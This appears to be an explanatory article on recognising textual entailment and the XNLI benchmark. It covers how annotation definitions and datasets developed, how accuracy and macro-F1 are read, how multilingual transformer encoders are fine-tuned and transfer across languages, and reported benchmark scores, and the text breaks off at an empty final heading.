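# Recognising textual entailment with multilingual transformer models: what accuracy figures mean and where they mislead

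## What recognising textual entailment asks, and how the test sets were made

Recognising textual entailment, which many researchers call natural language inference (NLI), is a natural language processing task in which a system receives two short texts, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether a person who read the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true. Developers use the task mainly to test models. They run a model on thousands of pairs that people have already labelled and report the proportion of matching labels as its accuracy. The standard set of pairs for multilingual models is XNLI, which covers fifteen languages, and papers on these models routinely report XNLI accuracy as a measure of how well a model handles languages other than English. Interpreting that figure requires knowing what question the annotators were answering and where the sentences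 came from.

The task usually has three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, showed their annotators the premise "A woman is on a beach with her feet in the water" with three example hypotheses. That the woman is outside follows from the premise, so the label is entailment. That she is in her living room conflicts with the premise, so the label is contradiction. The premise leaves open whether she has brown hair, so that hypothesis is neutral. Their annotators moved a slider instead of choosing a label, and these examples illustrated its two ends and its middle. Entailment runs only from premise to hypothesis, since a woman who is outside need not be on a beach.

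### A definition that appeals to readers

Under the working definition in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006), a text T entails a hypothesis H if, typically, "a human reading T would infer that H is most likely ...". The definition comes from the first Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge, a competition that the European research network PASCAL launched in 2005. Programs that answer questions, search documents or summarise news all have to recognise the same content in different wordings. For example, a program looking for the painter of *The Scream* has to recognise that a news report about the theft of "The Scream" by Edvard Munch contains the answer. The organisers wanted a single test of this ability, independent of any application.

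This reader has an ordinary command of the language and background knowledge. Annotators could assume that a company has a CEO and that the CEO is an employee, but could not rely on knowing what Yahoo had paid for Overture. The inference did not have to be certain. One premise in the set described a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis was that he died in 1993. The annotators marked the pair True, although in theory he could have been badly wounded in the shootout and died in 1994.

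Logicians use a stricter definition of entailment, under which one text entails another if the second is true in every possible situation in which the first is true. A pair of texts can meet either definition without meeting the other, and *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of both kinds. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not logically entail that there are Algerians in France, because Paris could come to belong to another country, yet ordinary readers draw the conclusion at once. Readers who learn that most of the passengers in a crash survived will infer that some died, although "most" is strictly compatible with "all". Conversely, a self-contradictory text logically entails every sentence, but nobody who reads that Oswego both is and is not the capital of New York would infer that El Paso is the capital of Texas.

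Korman and colleagues also found a problem with the PASCAL wording. Someone who reads "Lions are dangerous" would infer that they are reading something, and someone who reads "All your base are belong to us" would infer that the author is not a native speaker of English. Neither inference is what people mean by textual entailment. Korman and colleagues therefore limit the inference to what the two texts assert, and replace "would infer" with "would be justified in inferring". The first change probably matters little in practice. The second matters more because the data sets described below all rest on polling readers, which shows what they infer but not whether they are justified in inferring it.

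### The dispute over everyday inference

Researchers had disagreed from the start about whether the task should record the inferences readers make or set rules for them. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch argued in 2005 that the definition was too loose. By Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's account of the exchange, the three wanted it to state how much world knowledge an inference may draw on and to separate several kinds of inference. These include entailment proper; conventional implicature, a suggestion attached to a particular word, such as the contrast in "but"; and conversational implicature, which a listener gathers from the speaker's choice of one statement over another, as when "most" suggests "not all".

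Manning replied in 2006 that annotation should feel natural to people without training, and that systems should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. His standard, quoted in *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022), is "what a human would be happy to infer from a piece of text". *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006), the abstract of a talk from that April, gives the example of a report that Romano Prodi met George Bush to discuss abolishing farm subsidies in Europe and the US. A system should conclude that the two men have met and that the US has farm subsidies, but not that Bush abolished Europe's. The report states that the men met, but takes the subsidies for granted. A rulebook of the kind Zaenen and colleagues had in mind would presumably classify those two conclusions differently, whereas Manning accepts both because a reader would draw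 them.

The definition is vague about background knowledge, as Zaenen and colleagues complained, but a rule to fix it would be hard to write, because what counts as background depends on the hypothesis. One of the organisers' examples shows why. The premise described Yemen as an Arab state, and the annotators marked as True the hypothesis that its national language is Arabic. They could not simply assume that fact, because it was what they had to judge. But Dagan and colleagues thought an annotator might well assume it when judging whether someone who grew up in Yemen speaks Arabic.

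Nobody settled the argument, but later practice followed Manning's position. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe a choice between a precise task that may be impractical and an organic one that may be ill-defined, and they observe that the large data sets of the following decade put natural inferences ahead of strict guidelines. Manning was one of the four people who built the first of these data sets. As a result, a gold label, the label a data set treats as correct, usually rests only on the agreement of the people who happened to judge the pair.

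### From two labels to three

Test sets for inference are older than the PASCAL challenges. Linguists wrote one, FraCaS, by hand between 1993 and 1996. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, puts it at about 350 examples, sorted by points of meaning such as plurals, comparatives and ellipsis. Most of the hypotheses in FraCaS are questions, answered yes, no or don't know.

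The RTE challenges took their pairs from applications instead. The first challenge covered seven, including question answering, information retrieval and machine translation. For question answering, annotators took a question and a snippet of text returned by an existing system, then turned the question into a statement containing the proposed answer. A second annotator judged each pair without seeing where it came from. The two annotators agreed on roughly 80% of pairs, and the organisers discarded the rest. One organiser then removed a further 13% of the original pairs as possibly controversial. That left 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing, half True and half False. Three groups independently judged portions of the remaining pairs and matched the gold labels on 91% to 96% of them. These high figures exclude the third of the original pairs that had already been removed, which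 were the ones people found hard.

Sixteen groups entered systems, which scored between 50% and 60% accuracy. A program outside the competition that measured little more than word overlap reached 58%.

The label False covered two different situations, as Dagan and colleagues acknowledged. In one pair, the premise had someone attending a ceremony in Washington to commemorate the landings in Normandy, and they regarded the hypothesis that Washington is located in Normandy as false given that text. Strictly, it takes background knowledge to rule this out. In another pair, the hypothesis was a garbled machine translation about job figures, and the premise left its truth unknown. They raised the possibility of a third label. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, the first three rounds had two labels, while the fourth and fifth offered both a two-way and a three-way version.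 By then the series had moved to the United States, where it became part of the Text Analysis Conference in 2008, according to NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011). The definition hardly changed, and *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* still used the wording of the first round.

When contradiction became a separate label, it was defined as loosely as entailment. In *What's That Supposed to Mean?*, De Marneffe (2012), who annotated contradictions in the RTE sets, counted two texts as contradictory when people would think it extremely unlikely that both are true. For example, one article might report that 100 people were working inside a factory where police defused some rockets, and another that 100 people were injured. Both could logically be true, but readers take them to conflict.

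Sets of this size were too small to train a neural network on. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman et al., 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which was made large enough by having crowd workers write the hypotheses. According to Poliak, a worker saw a premise, which was a photograph caption from the Flickr30k collection, and wrote one sentence that it entails, one that it contradicts and one that is neutral. For the development and test portions, several other workers then labelled each pair, and the majority label became the gold label. MultiNLI, SNLI's successor, used the same method but drew its premises from a wider range of writing and speech, including letters, fiction and telephone conversations. Together the two corpora hold nearly a million English pairs.

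In the RTE challenges, an annotator found or adapted a pair of texts and then judged it, whereas workers on SNLI and MultiNLI were given a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it. This method produces evenly balanced labels and is cheap, but the wording of a hypothesis can carry clues to the label that prompted it. The writers' freedom is also visible in the data. One MultiNLI premise reads "Tax records show Waters earned around $65,000 in 2000", and in the hypothesis labelled entailment, the records show "clearly" that "he" earned "a lovely $65k". The premise does not support "clearly", "he" or "lovely", and an annotator who shared Zaenen's views would presumably have objected to all three.

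### How XNLI came about

Attempts to extend the task across languages had so far been small. In 2011, Mehdad and colleagues translated English entailment data, and Negri and colleagues annotated sentences from parallel texts. SemEval, a series of competitions in which research groups work on the same data, ran a cross-lingual entailment task in 2012 and 2013, with the two texts of each pair in different languages. Agić and Schluter later had 1,332 SNLI pairs translated by hand into four languages.

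In *XNLI*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) built the set that became the standard. They first needed new English material, because the makers of MultiNLI had kept their test portion private. They sampled 250 sentences from each of MultiNLI's ten sources and checked that none appeared in the published corpus. Nine of the sources belong to the Open American National Corpus, which includes telephone calls, government documents and articles from the magazine *Slate*. The tenth is Rafael Sabatini's 1922 novel *Captain Blood*. Workers from the pool used for MultiNLI then wrote three hypotheses for each of the 2,500 premises, one per label, which gave 7,500 pairs.

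Four other workers also labelled each pair. Their labels and the writer's intended label made five votes, and the gold label is whichever label received at least three. This produced a gold label for 93% of the pairs. The other 7%, some 525 pairs, must have split two, two and one, since any other split of five votes over three labels gives a majority. Conneau and colleagues kept these pairs in their experiments but gave them a special mark instead of a label. The gold label does not show whether all five people agreed or only three did.

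Professional translators then put the English sentences into 14 other languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, French, German, Greek, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Thai, Turkish, Urdu and Vietnamese. They translated premises and hypotheses separately, so that a premise could not affect the translation of its hypothesis. Conneau and colleagues copied the English labels to the translated pairs. The full corpus therefore has 112,500 labelled pairs, but people judged only 7,500 of them to produce the gold labels. If an English label is wrong, its 14 copies are most likely wrong too. Unlike SNLI and MultiNLI, XNLI has no hand-made training portion. It is meant to test models that learned the task in one language, normally English, on pairs in other languages.

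Conneau and colleagues translated the test sentences rather than hiring people to write hypotheses in languages such as Hindi or Turkish, for three reasons. First, speakers of different languages might respond somewhat differently to the prompts, and translation keeps the test's content as similar as possible across languages, so that a lower score in Urdu than in French does not merely reflect harder Urdu questions. Second, they could rely on a pool of workers they already trusted. Third, because every sentence exists in every language, researchers can pair an Arabic premise with a Bulgarian hypothesis. The fifteen languages give 225 combinations of premise and hypothesis language, or about 1.7 million possible test pairs, though Conneau and colleagues did not use any of the mixed-language pairs.

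The argument from comparability is good if the aim is to compare languages. It is weaker if the aim is to find out how a model will do on what people write in Urdu, as Conneau and colleagues admitted. They cited research on sentiment in which most of the differences between people's judgements of Arabic sentences and of their English translations came from culture, and wrote that a translated corpus does not capture such differences. The Chinese portion, for example, has a premise from *Slate* about how Americans came to see somebody's performance as an "independent adviser", apparently a rendering of the American office of independent counsel. A Chinese magazine would be unlikely to print such a sentence. Conneau and colleagues also recognised that translation might change the relation between two sentences, and had bilingual annotators relabel a small sample to check.

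### Accuracy, chance and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model's label equals the gold label. To interpret it one needs the score of a model that ignores the text altogether. Suppose such a model picks label $i$ with probability $q_i$, whatever the pair, and a share $p_i$ of the gold labels are $i$. Its expected accuracy is

$$\sum_i p_i q_i .$$

With three equally common labels, every $p_i$ is 1/3, and since the $q_i$ add up to 1, the sum is 1/3 no matter how the model guesses. Chance is about 33% on a three-label set with balanced labels, compared with 50% in the first RTE challenge, so an accuracy of 60% is unimpressive on the RTE pairs but fairly respectable on XNLI. On a small set, a guesser can also score above chance by luck. Dagan and colleagues give 53.5% as the accuracy a run on their 800 pairs had to exceed to beat random guessing at the usual 5% significance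 level.

If the labels are not balanced, the best blind strategy is always to answer with the commonest one. On a set of 100 pairs of which 80 are neutral, that earns 80%. Researchers who work with such sets often report macro-F1 instead. It starts from two quantities for each label: precision, the share of the model's uses of the label that are right, and recall, the share of the label's true cases that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean,

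$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which is low if either of them is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels, so a rare label counts for as much as a common one. The model that always answers "neutral" has an F1 of 0.89 on neutral and 0 on the other two labels, and its macro-F1 is 0.30.

Here is an invented example with 30 pairs, ten for each gold label. Each row shows how the model labelled the ten.

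| Gold label | Predicted entailment | Predicted neutral | Predicted contradiction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Neutral | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Contradiction | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The model labels 9 + 5 + 8 = 22 of the 30 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 73%. Its macro-F1 is also 0.73. The two figures are usually close when the labels are balanced, which is why papers on XNLI can report accuracy alone. Neither figure shows that the model labels only half of the neutral pairs correctly and most of the other neutral pairs as entailments. Similarly, some systems in the first RTE challenge found only 10% to 30% of the true entailments, but this did not lower their overall accuracy because they did correspondingly well on the False pairs. Dagan and colleagues found that no system's F1 for the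 True label was significantly better than the 0.67 obtained by always answering True.

### What a transformer encoder is

Most of the multilingual models with published XNLI scores are built on a pre-trained transformer encoder, a neural network that turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token (a word or part of a word). The encoder starts with a stock vector for each token, adds information about the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, each token's vector takes in a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the tokens in the text, an operation called self-attention. The network computes a score $s_{ij}$ for how much token $j$ matters to token $i$, and converts the scores into weights $a_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$, which add up to 1 for each $i$. freeCodeCamp's *How Neural Machine Translation Works* gives the example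 of a sentence about meeting near the river bank, where a large weight on "river" moves the vector for "bank" towards the waterside meaning and away from the financial one. The scores depend on the network's parameters, often hundreds of millions of numbers, which are set during pre-training. Developers hide some of the words in a very large body of ordinary text, have the network predict them, and gradually adjust the parameters to improve the predictions. This requires no labelled data. In a multilingual encoder, the text comes from many languages, around a hundred in the best-known cases, and all of them share a single set of parameters. To learn the three labels of the entailment task, the network also needs labelled pairs.

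## How a multilingual encoder is fine-tuned to judge entailment

Fine-tuning means training a pre-trained network further on labelled examples of one task. For entailment, most researchers follow the procedure that *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced along with the English encoder of the same name. They fine-tune its multilingual version, mBERT, and later encoders in the same way, with small changes. The procedure adds only a few thousand parameters to a network that already has hundreds of millions.

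### One pair through the model

In one XNLI pair, the premise is "You don't have to stay there", the hypothesis is "You can leave", and the label is entailment. A program called a tokenizer first cuts both sentences into subwords, pieces from a fixed list shared by all the model's languages. A common English word such as "leave" is usually a single piece, while words from languages with less training text tend to break into several. The Swahili verb "inadumu" ("it lasts"), from another XNLI hypothesis, might become "ina" and "dumu".

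The two texts then become one sequence: a special classification token, the premise, a separator token, the hypothesis, and a second separator. BERT also adds a vector to each token to mark which text it belongs to. Self-attention runs over the whole sequence, so from the first layer the representation of "leave" can draw on "stay" and "don't". The baseline systems that Conneau and colleagues built for XNLI in 2018 encoded each sentence as a separate vector before comparing the two, so the premise could not affect how the hypothesis was encoded.

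The classifier uses only the final-layer vector of the classification token. In a base-sized model, this vector has 768 numbers. Devlin and colleagues warn that it is not a meaningful summary of the text before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network so that the classifier can use the vector to predict the entailment label.

A linear layer turns this vector $h$ into three outputs, one per label, by computing $z = Wh$. The 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights in $W$ are the only new parameters. Some classifiers are slightly larger, such as the one in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual Masked Language Models* (2022), which has two linear layers with a tanh function between them. The softmax function then converts the outputs into probabilities $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

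Suppose the outputs for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 2.0, 0.5 and -1.0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 9.41, so the probabilities are about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. During testing, the program picks the label with the highest probability. A correct label therefore counts the same towards accuracy whether it had a probability of 0.79 or won narrowly with 0.35.

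Training does distinguish between them, because it minimises the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\ln p_{\text{gold}}$, where $p_{\text{gold}}$ is the probability the model gave to the gold label. In the example, the loss is 0.24 if the gold label is entailment, 1.74 if it is neutral and 3.24 if it is contradiction. The derivative of the loss with respect to output $k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the gold label and $p_k$ for the others. If the gold label is neutral, the derivatives are 0.79, -0.82 and 0.04, and the next training step pushes the entailment output down and the neutral output up. If it is entailment, they are only -0.21, 0.18 and 0.04. The backpropagation algorithm carries these corrections back through $W$ into every layer of the encoder. The model therefore learns most from pairs on which its prediction differs from the gold label, even when the prediction was right and the annotators were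 wrong.

### The usual recipe

The training pairs nearly always come from MultiNLI, which has about 393,000. Devlin and colleagues made three passes (epochs) through the data, processing 32 pairs at a time, for about 12,300 updates per epoch and 37,000 in all. The learning rate sets the size of each update. They tried rates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 × 10⁻⁵ and kept whichever did best on the development pairs, which are labelled pairs held back for such choices.

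The procedure has hardly changed. In *MMBERT*, Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) also used batches of 32 to fine-tune mmBERT, an encoder from Johns Hopkins University. They tried seven learning rates and between one and ten epochs, and most of the models they compared did best at a learning rate of 2 or 3 × 10⁻⁵. Fine-tuning takes a modest amount of computing, about 12 hours on a single graphics processor for mBERT, as Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) report in *Don't Use English Dev*.

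Choosing which checkpoint to test is more troublesome. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, and under strict rules for cross-lingual transfer, researchers may use only English development pairs to choose one. Keung and colleagues tested how well this works by fine-tuning mBERT ten times with different random seeds. They saved a checkpoint after every 2% of the training data and kept the one from each run with the best English development accuracy. The ten chosen checkpoints were within 0.9 points of each other on the English pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 51.0% to 55.3% on the Thai test set and from 47.8% to 50.9% on the Swahili one.

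Keung and colleagues also sampled pairs of checkpoints and checked whether English development accuracy and test accuracy in another language changed in the same direction. They did so 88% of the time for French, but only 44% for Swahili and 35% for Turkish, both below the 50% expected by chance. The Turkish sentences are translations of English ones, so differences in content are an unlikely cause. Keung and colleagues attribute the result to forgetting, in which a model fine-tuned only on English loses some of what it had learned about other languages. This seems plausible, though they inferred it from the accuracy figures and did not test it separately.

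Their remedy was to publish a second score alongside the usual one, from the checkpoint that does best on development pairs in the target language. For XLM-R, Facebook AI's encoder for 100 languages, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) instead chose one checkpoint using the development pairs of all the languages together. They conceded in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* that this is not fully zero-shot. For XLM-100, an older 100-language model, they report an XNLI average of 71.3% with a separate checkpoint chosen for each language and 70.7% with one chosen for all. A half-point difference between two papers may therefore be due only to different selection rules.

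### Why English examples help in Swahili

It is not obvious that any of this should work in a language with no labelled pairs. The usual explanation is that pre-training puts texts with similar meanings in similar places, whatever their language. Suppose the encoder gives an English pair the final vector $h$ and its Swahili translation the vector $h + d$. The outputs for the Swahili pair are then

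$$W(h + d) = Wh + Wd ,$$

and the label changes only if $Wd$ is large enough to reorder the outputs. In the example above, neutral would have to gain more than 1.5 on entailment. The two vectors do not have to coincide, since a difference in a direction that $W$ ignores does no harm.

For XNLI's own baselines, Conneau and colleagues used translated sentences to train an encoder for each new language to match a fixed English one. By contrast, mBERT learned from raw Wikipedia text in 104 languages with no explicit cross-lingual objective, according to *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019).

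If an encoder lays out its vectors the same way in every language, the difference between a sentence's vector and its translation's should depend on the two languages and not on the sentence. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) describes a test of this kind, which averages the difference from English to German over 5,000 sentence pairs, adds the average to each English vector, and counts how often the nearest German vector belongs to the right translation. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, found that mBERT's vectors split into a language-specific part and a language-neutral part. The neutral part was good enough to match words and sentences across languages with high accuracy, but not to estimate the quality of a machine translation. Judging entailment is arguably more like estimating quality, since "You can leave" and "You can't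 leave" are about the same thing but can get opposite labels when paired with the same premise.

Researchers first suspected that the common layout came from strings that many languages share, such as "DNA" or "Paris", which could act as anchors. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, tested this by pre-training small eight-layer encoders, each on English and one other language. They varied what the two languages shared, fine-tuned on English pairs and measured XNLI accuracy in the other language:

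| What English and the other language share | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 73.6 | 68.7 | 68.3 |
| Everything except identical strings | 72.1 | 67.5 | 67.7 |
| Stock vectors and the top five layers | 72.4 | 65.0 | 63.1 |
| Stock vectors and the top two layers | 61.9 | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| The top two layers only | 51.6 | 35.8 | 34.4 |

Removing every shared string lowered scores by about one point. Giving each language its own lower layers lowered them far more, and with only two layers in common, scores for Russian and Chinese fell almost to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that a network that must handle two languages with the same parameters saves capacity by giving similar texts similar vectors. They also found that a simple rotation can roughly align the vectors of encoders trained separately on single languages. Different languages seem to produce similarly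 shaped vector spaces on their own, and joint training then aligns them.

*Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* likewise reports transfer with no overlap in subwords, and finds that the network's depth and size affect transfer but the number of attention heads does not. *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT* (2020) summarises a related experiment in which a model transferred from English to a version of English with altered vocabulary, but failed when the experimenters scrambled the word order. This suggests that the encoder relies more on how words pattern together than on their spelling.

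This explanation has limits. Russian and Chinese did worse than French in every row of the table, and Wu and colleagues concluded that similarity between languages is quite important. Other researchers had found that transfer improves with subword overlap. *When is BERT Multilingual?* (2021) reviews these conflicting results and mentions earlier work that found no simple rule for when transfer works.

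Bringing the vectors of translations closer together does not reliably help either. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) gave XLM-R extra training to do this, then fine-tuned it on English and tested it in nine languages. On a sentence classification task, XLM-R without the extra training scored 88%. With full fine-tuning, the extra training changed the score by between -4 and +1 points, depending on the method. When they froze the encoder and trained only the final layer, the change ranged from -20 to +15 points. Measures of how close the vectors were did not reliably predict whether the score would rise or fall. They did not test entailment, but the equation above suggests why something similar might happen there. Transfer depends on whether the vectors agree in the directions the classifier uses, and full fine-tuning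 can change those directions anyway.

### The cost of adding languages

A network trained on a hundred languages has to share its parameters among them. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues measured the effect by pre-training models of the same size on Wikipedia text in different numbers of languages. They tracked average XNLI accuracy over seven of the test languages, including Swahili and Urdu. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially for languages with little text, which benefit from related ones. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in every language, a decline they call the curse of multilinguality. The average was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

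Widening the network's layers allowed a model trained on 30 languages to catch up with one trained on 7, but a model trained on 100 still lagged behind. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the vocabulary, which was fixed at 150,000 subwords. With few entries per language, the tokenizer splits words into small pieces that mean little on their own. In a separate test on 100 languages, enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 subwords raised average XNLI accuracy by 2.8 points, even though the rest of the network was shrunk to keep the total number of parameters constant. Going from 128,000 to 512,000 without shrinking the rest of the network raised accuracy by more than 3 points.

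XLM-R builds on these experiments. Its vocabulary has 250,000 subwords. The base model has 12 layers and 270 million parameters, and the large model has 24 layers and 550 million. In the base model, the subword vectors account for 250,000 × 768 = 192 million parameters, about 70% of the total. The only pre-training task is to predict hidden subwords, and the input contains no language label.

The text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because Wikipedia has too little text in many languages. To keep English from dominating, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues sampled each language in proportion to $n^{0.3}$, where $n$ is the amount of text in that language. Their corpus holds about 150 times as much English as Basque, measured by file size. Since $150^{0.3}$ is about 4.5, English would appear in training only four or five times as often as Basque. A lower exponent favours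 languages with little text over those with a lot, and 0.3 gave the best overall result.

### Four ways to use English training pairs

Researchers have four main ways of using English training pairs to classify a Swahili test pair. One such test pair, from XNLI, contains the word "inadumu". The premise describes a plastic automatic weapon, the hypothesis says that the weapon lasts longer than a metal one, and the label is neutral.

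| Regime | Fine-tune on | To label the Swahili pair | Models for 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer | English pairs | Give it to the model in Swahili | One |
| Translate-test | English pairs | Machine-translate it into English first | One, plus a translation system |
| Translate-train | English pairs machine-translated into Swahili | Give it to the model in Swahili | Fifteen |
| Training on all translations | English pairs and all 14 translations of them | Give it to the model in Swahili | One |

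Zero-shot transfer is the only method that uses no translation system, so it most directly tests what the model learned about Swahili in pre-training. Translate-test barely tests this, because the classifier receives only English text and can be an encoder pre-trained only on English. The translate-test score depends as much on the translation system as on the classifier, and anyone who uses this method in practice has to translate every input.

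In the two regimes that use translated training pairs, developers translate the pairs only once, before fine-tuning, and copy the English labels across. XNLI's creators supply these machine translations. With translate-train, developers must train and maintain a separate classifier for each language. Training on all translations avoids this by pooling them, which gives one model about 5.9 million pairs, though these are 15 versions of the same 393,000. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues compare this to data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered copies of its examples. In their tests, it raised XLM-R's average accuracy by 2.7 points over zero-shot transfer. When two papers use different regimes, readers can easily mistake a gap of this size for evidence of a better model.

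### What mmBERT and MrBERT changed

XLM-R was the standard multilingual encoder for about six years. Its successors, such as mmBERT, borrow their architecture from ModernBERT, a 2024 English encoder. The base version of mmBERT has 22 layers, a vocabulary of 256,000 subwords and 307 million parameters, of which 110 million are outside the embeddings. In two out of every three layers, each token attends only to a window of 128 tokens around it, and in the third it attends to the whole text. mmBERT also skips the padding added to short texts in a batch. As a result, it can read 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for XLM-R, and runs more than twice as fast on texts of mixed length.

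Little of this matters for XNLI accuracy as such. An average XNLI pair is some 25 to 40 words long, depending on the language, so it usually fits inside a single window. Any gain in accuracy more likely comes from the pre-training, which Marone and colleagues changed considerably. They trained on about 3 trillion tokens of better-filtered text, in three phases:

| Phase | Tokens | Languages | Share of tokens hidden | Sampling exponent |
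|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 2.3 trillion | 60 | 30% | 0.7 |
| Middle | 600 billion | 110 | 15% | 0.5 |
| Final | 100 billion | 1,833 | 5% | 0.3 |

The model learns first from languages with a lot of text and adds those with little text late in training, when it can build on related languages and does not have to see the same few texts repeatedly. Marone and colleagues give the example of learning Icelandic and then quickly picking up Faroese. They tested this approach on question answering in Faroese and Tigrinya, which appear only in the final phase. Using all 1,833 languages in that phase, rather than 110, raised F1 by 15.4 points in Faroese and 12.1 in Tigrinya. They lacked the resources to rerun the main training with a constant masking rate, so how much the falling rate contributed there is unknown.

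*MrBERT* (Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center that was trained on only 35 languages plus computer code. The model has the same ModernBERT design as mmBERT and a similar size, at 308 million parameters. Its training data contained 6.1 trillion tokens, about two-thirds of them English. Unlike XLM-R and mmBERT, MrBERT was also trained on some parallel text, in which a special marker joins a sentence to its translation, but this made up less than 0.1% of the data.

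Tamayo and colleagues then made smaller versions for Spanish and Catalan. They replaced the multilingual vocabulary with about 50,000 subwords chosen for the target language, kept the embeddings of subwords that appear in both vocabularies, and continued pre-training on equal parts of English and the target language. This halved the model to 150 million parameters, almost entirely by removing embeddings. They also trained variants that can run with only a quarter of their attention heads, at up to 2.4 times the speed.

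MrBERT's training data covers seven of the fifteen XNLI languages: English, French, Spanish, German, Greek, Bulgarian and Russian. Tamayo and colleagues tested it only on languages it was trained on. Its XNLI average therefore leaves out Swahili, Urdu, Thai and other languages on which encoders tend to do worst, so it is not comparable with an average over all fifteen.

### Adapting a decoder instead

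The large language models behind chatbots are mostly decoders, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token. In a decoder, each token can attend only to those before it. If the premise comes first, tokens in the hypothesis can attend to the premise, but not the other way round.

The simplest way to use a decoder for entailment is prompting, which changes none of its parameters. The user writes the premise and the hypothesis, asks whether the second follows from the first, and lists the allowed answers, perhaps after a few solved examples. A program can then read the probability of each label word as the next token. If "yes" gets 0.30, "maybe" 0.10 and "no" 0.05, dividing by their sum gives 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11, which play the same role as the encoder's three probabilities. The choice of label words can affect the result, because a decoder may give "yes" a higher probability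 than "maybe" whatever the pair. The program can instead have the model write a full answer, often with reasoning first, and search it for the label. This takes more computation, because a decoder needs another pass for every token it writes, while an encoder with a classifier produces its probabilities in a single pass, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes.

Developers can also fine-tune a decoder on labelled pairs, with the right label word at the end of each prompt. The loss is again a negative log probability, this time of the label word among all the tokens in the vocabulary. Updating every parameter of a large decoder takes a lot of memory and computation, so developers often freeze the original weights and train a small correction. In low-rank adaptation, the most common method, a weight matrix $M$ becomes $M + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is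 short and wide. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a correction of rank 8, developers train 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Small encoders seem to outperform small decoders. Marone and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small decoder from Google, with the same range of settings as their encoders. It reached 69.0% on XNLI, compared with 73.6% for the small version of mmBERT, which has about half as many parameters. But this comparison includes only one decoder, which is much smaller than the models people normally prompt.

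## Benchmark scores and what moves them

Most later papers measure progress on XNLI against the scores in the 2019 XLM-R paper, in which Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues compared their encoder with its predecessors. Each row below gives accuracy in three of the languages and the average over all 15.

| Model | Use of the English training pairs | English | Swahili | Urdu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
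| mBERT | Zero-shot transfer | 82.1 | 50.4 | 58.0 | 66.3 |
| XLM, 15 languages | Zero-shot transfer | 85.0 | 68.4 | 67.3 | 75.1 |
| XLM-R base | Zero-shot transfer | 85.8 | 66.5 | 68.3 | 76.2 |
| XLM-R large | Zero-shot transfer | 89.1 | 73.9 | 73.8 | 80.9 |
| RoBERTa, English only | Translate-test | 91.3 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 77.8 |
| XLM-R base | Training on all translations | 85.4 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
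| XLM-R large | Training on all translations | 89.1 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 83.6 |

XLM-R large scores 7 points higher than mBERT on XNLI in English and 23.5 points higher in Swahili. Much of the Swahili gain comes from more training text. When the XLM-R team pre-trained two seven-language models of the same design, one on Wikipedia and one on the larger Common Crawl, the Common Crawl model did better by 1.8 points in French and 10.4 in Swahili. Longer training also helped. Developers had been stopping when a model no longer got better at predicting held-out text, but XNLI accuracy kept rising after that point. The XLM-R team raised an older model's average accuracy from 71.3% to over 75%, mainly by training for longer and in larger batches.

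XLM-R large scores 15 points lower in Urdu than in English, so its 80.9% average describes neither language well. Poor translations in the test set may explain some of that gap. Training on all translations helps most where zero-shot transfer is weakest, adding about 4 points in Swahili and Urdu and nothing in English. Translate-test does surprisingly well, with an English-only encoder beating XLM-R base on average. Its machine translations date from 2018, and a better system might well raise the score.

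### Larger and newer encoders

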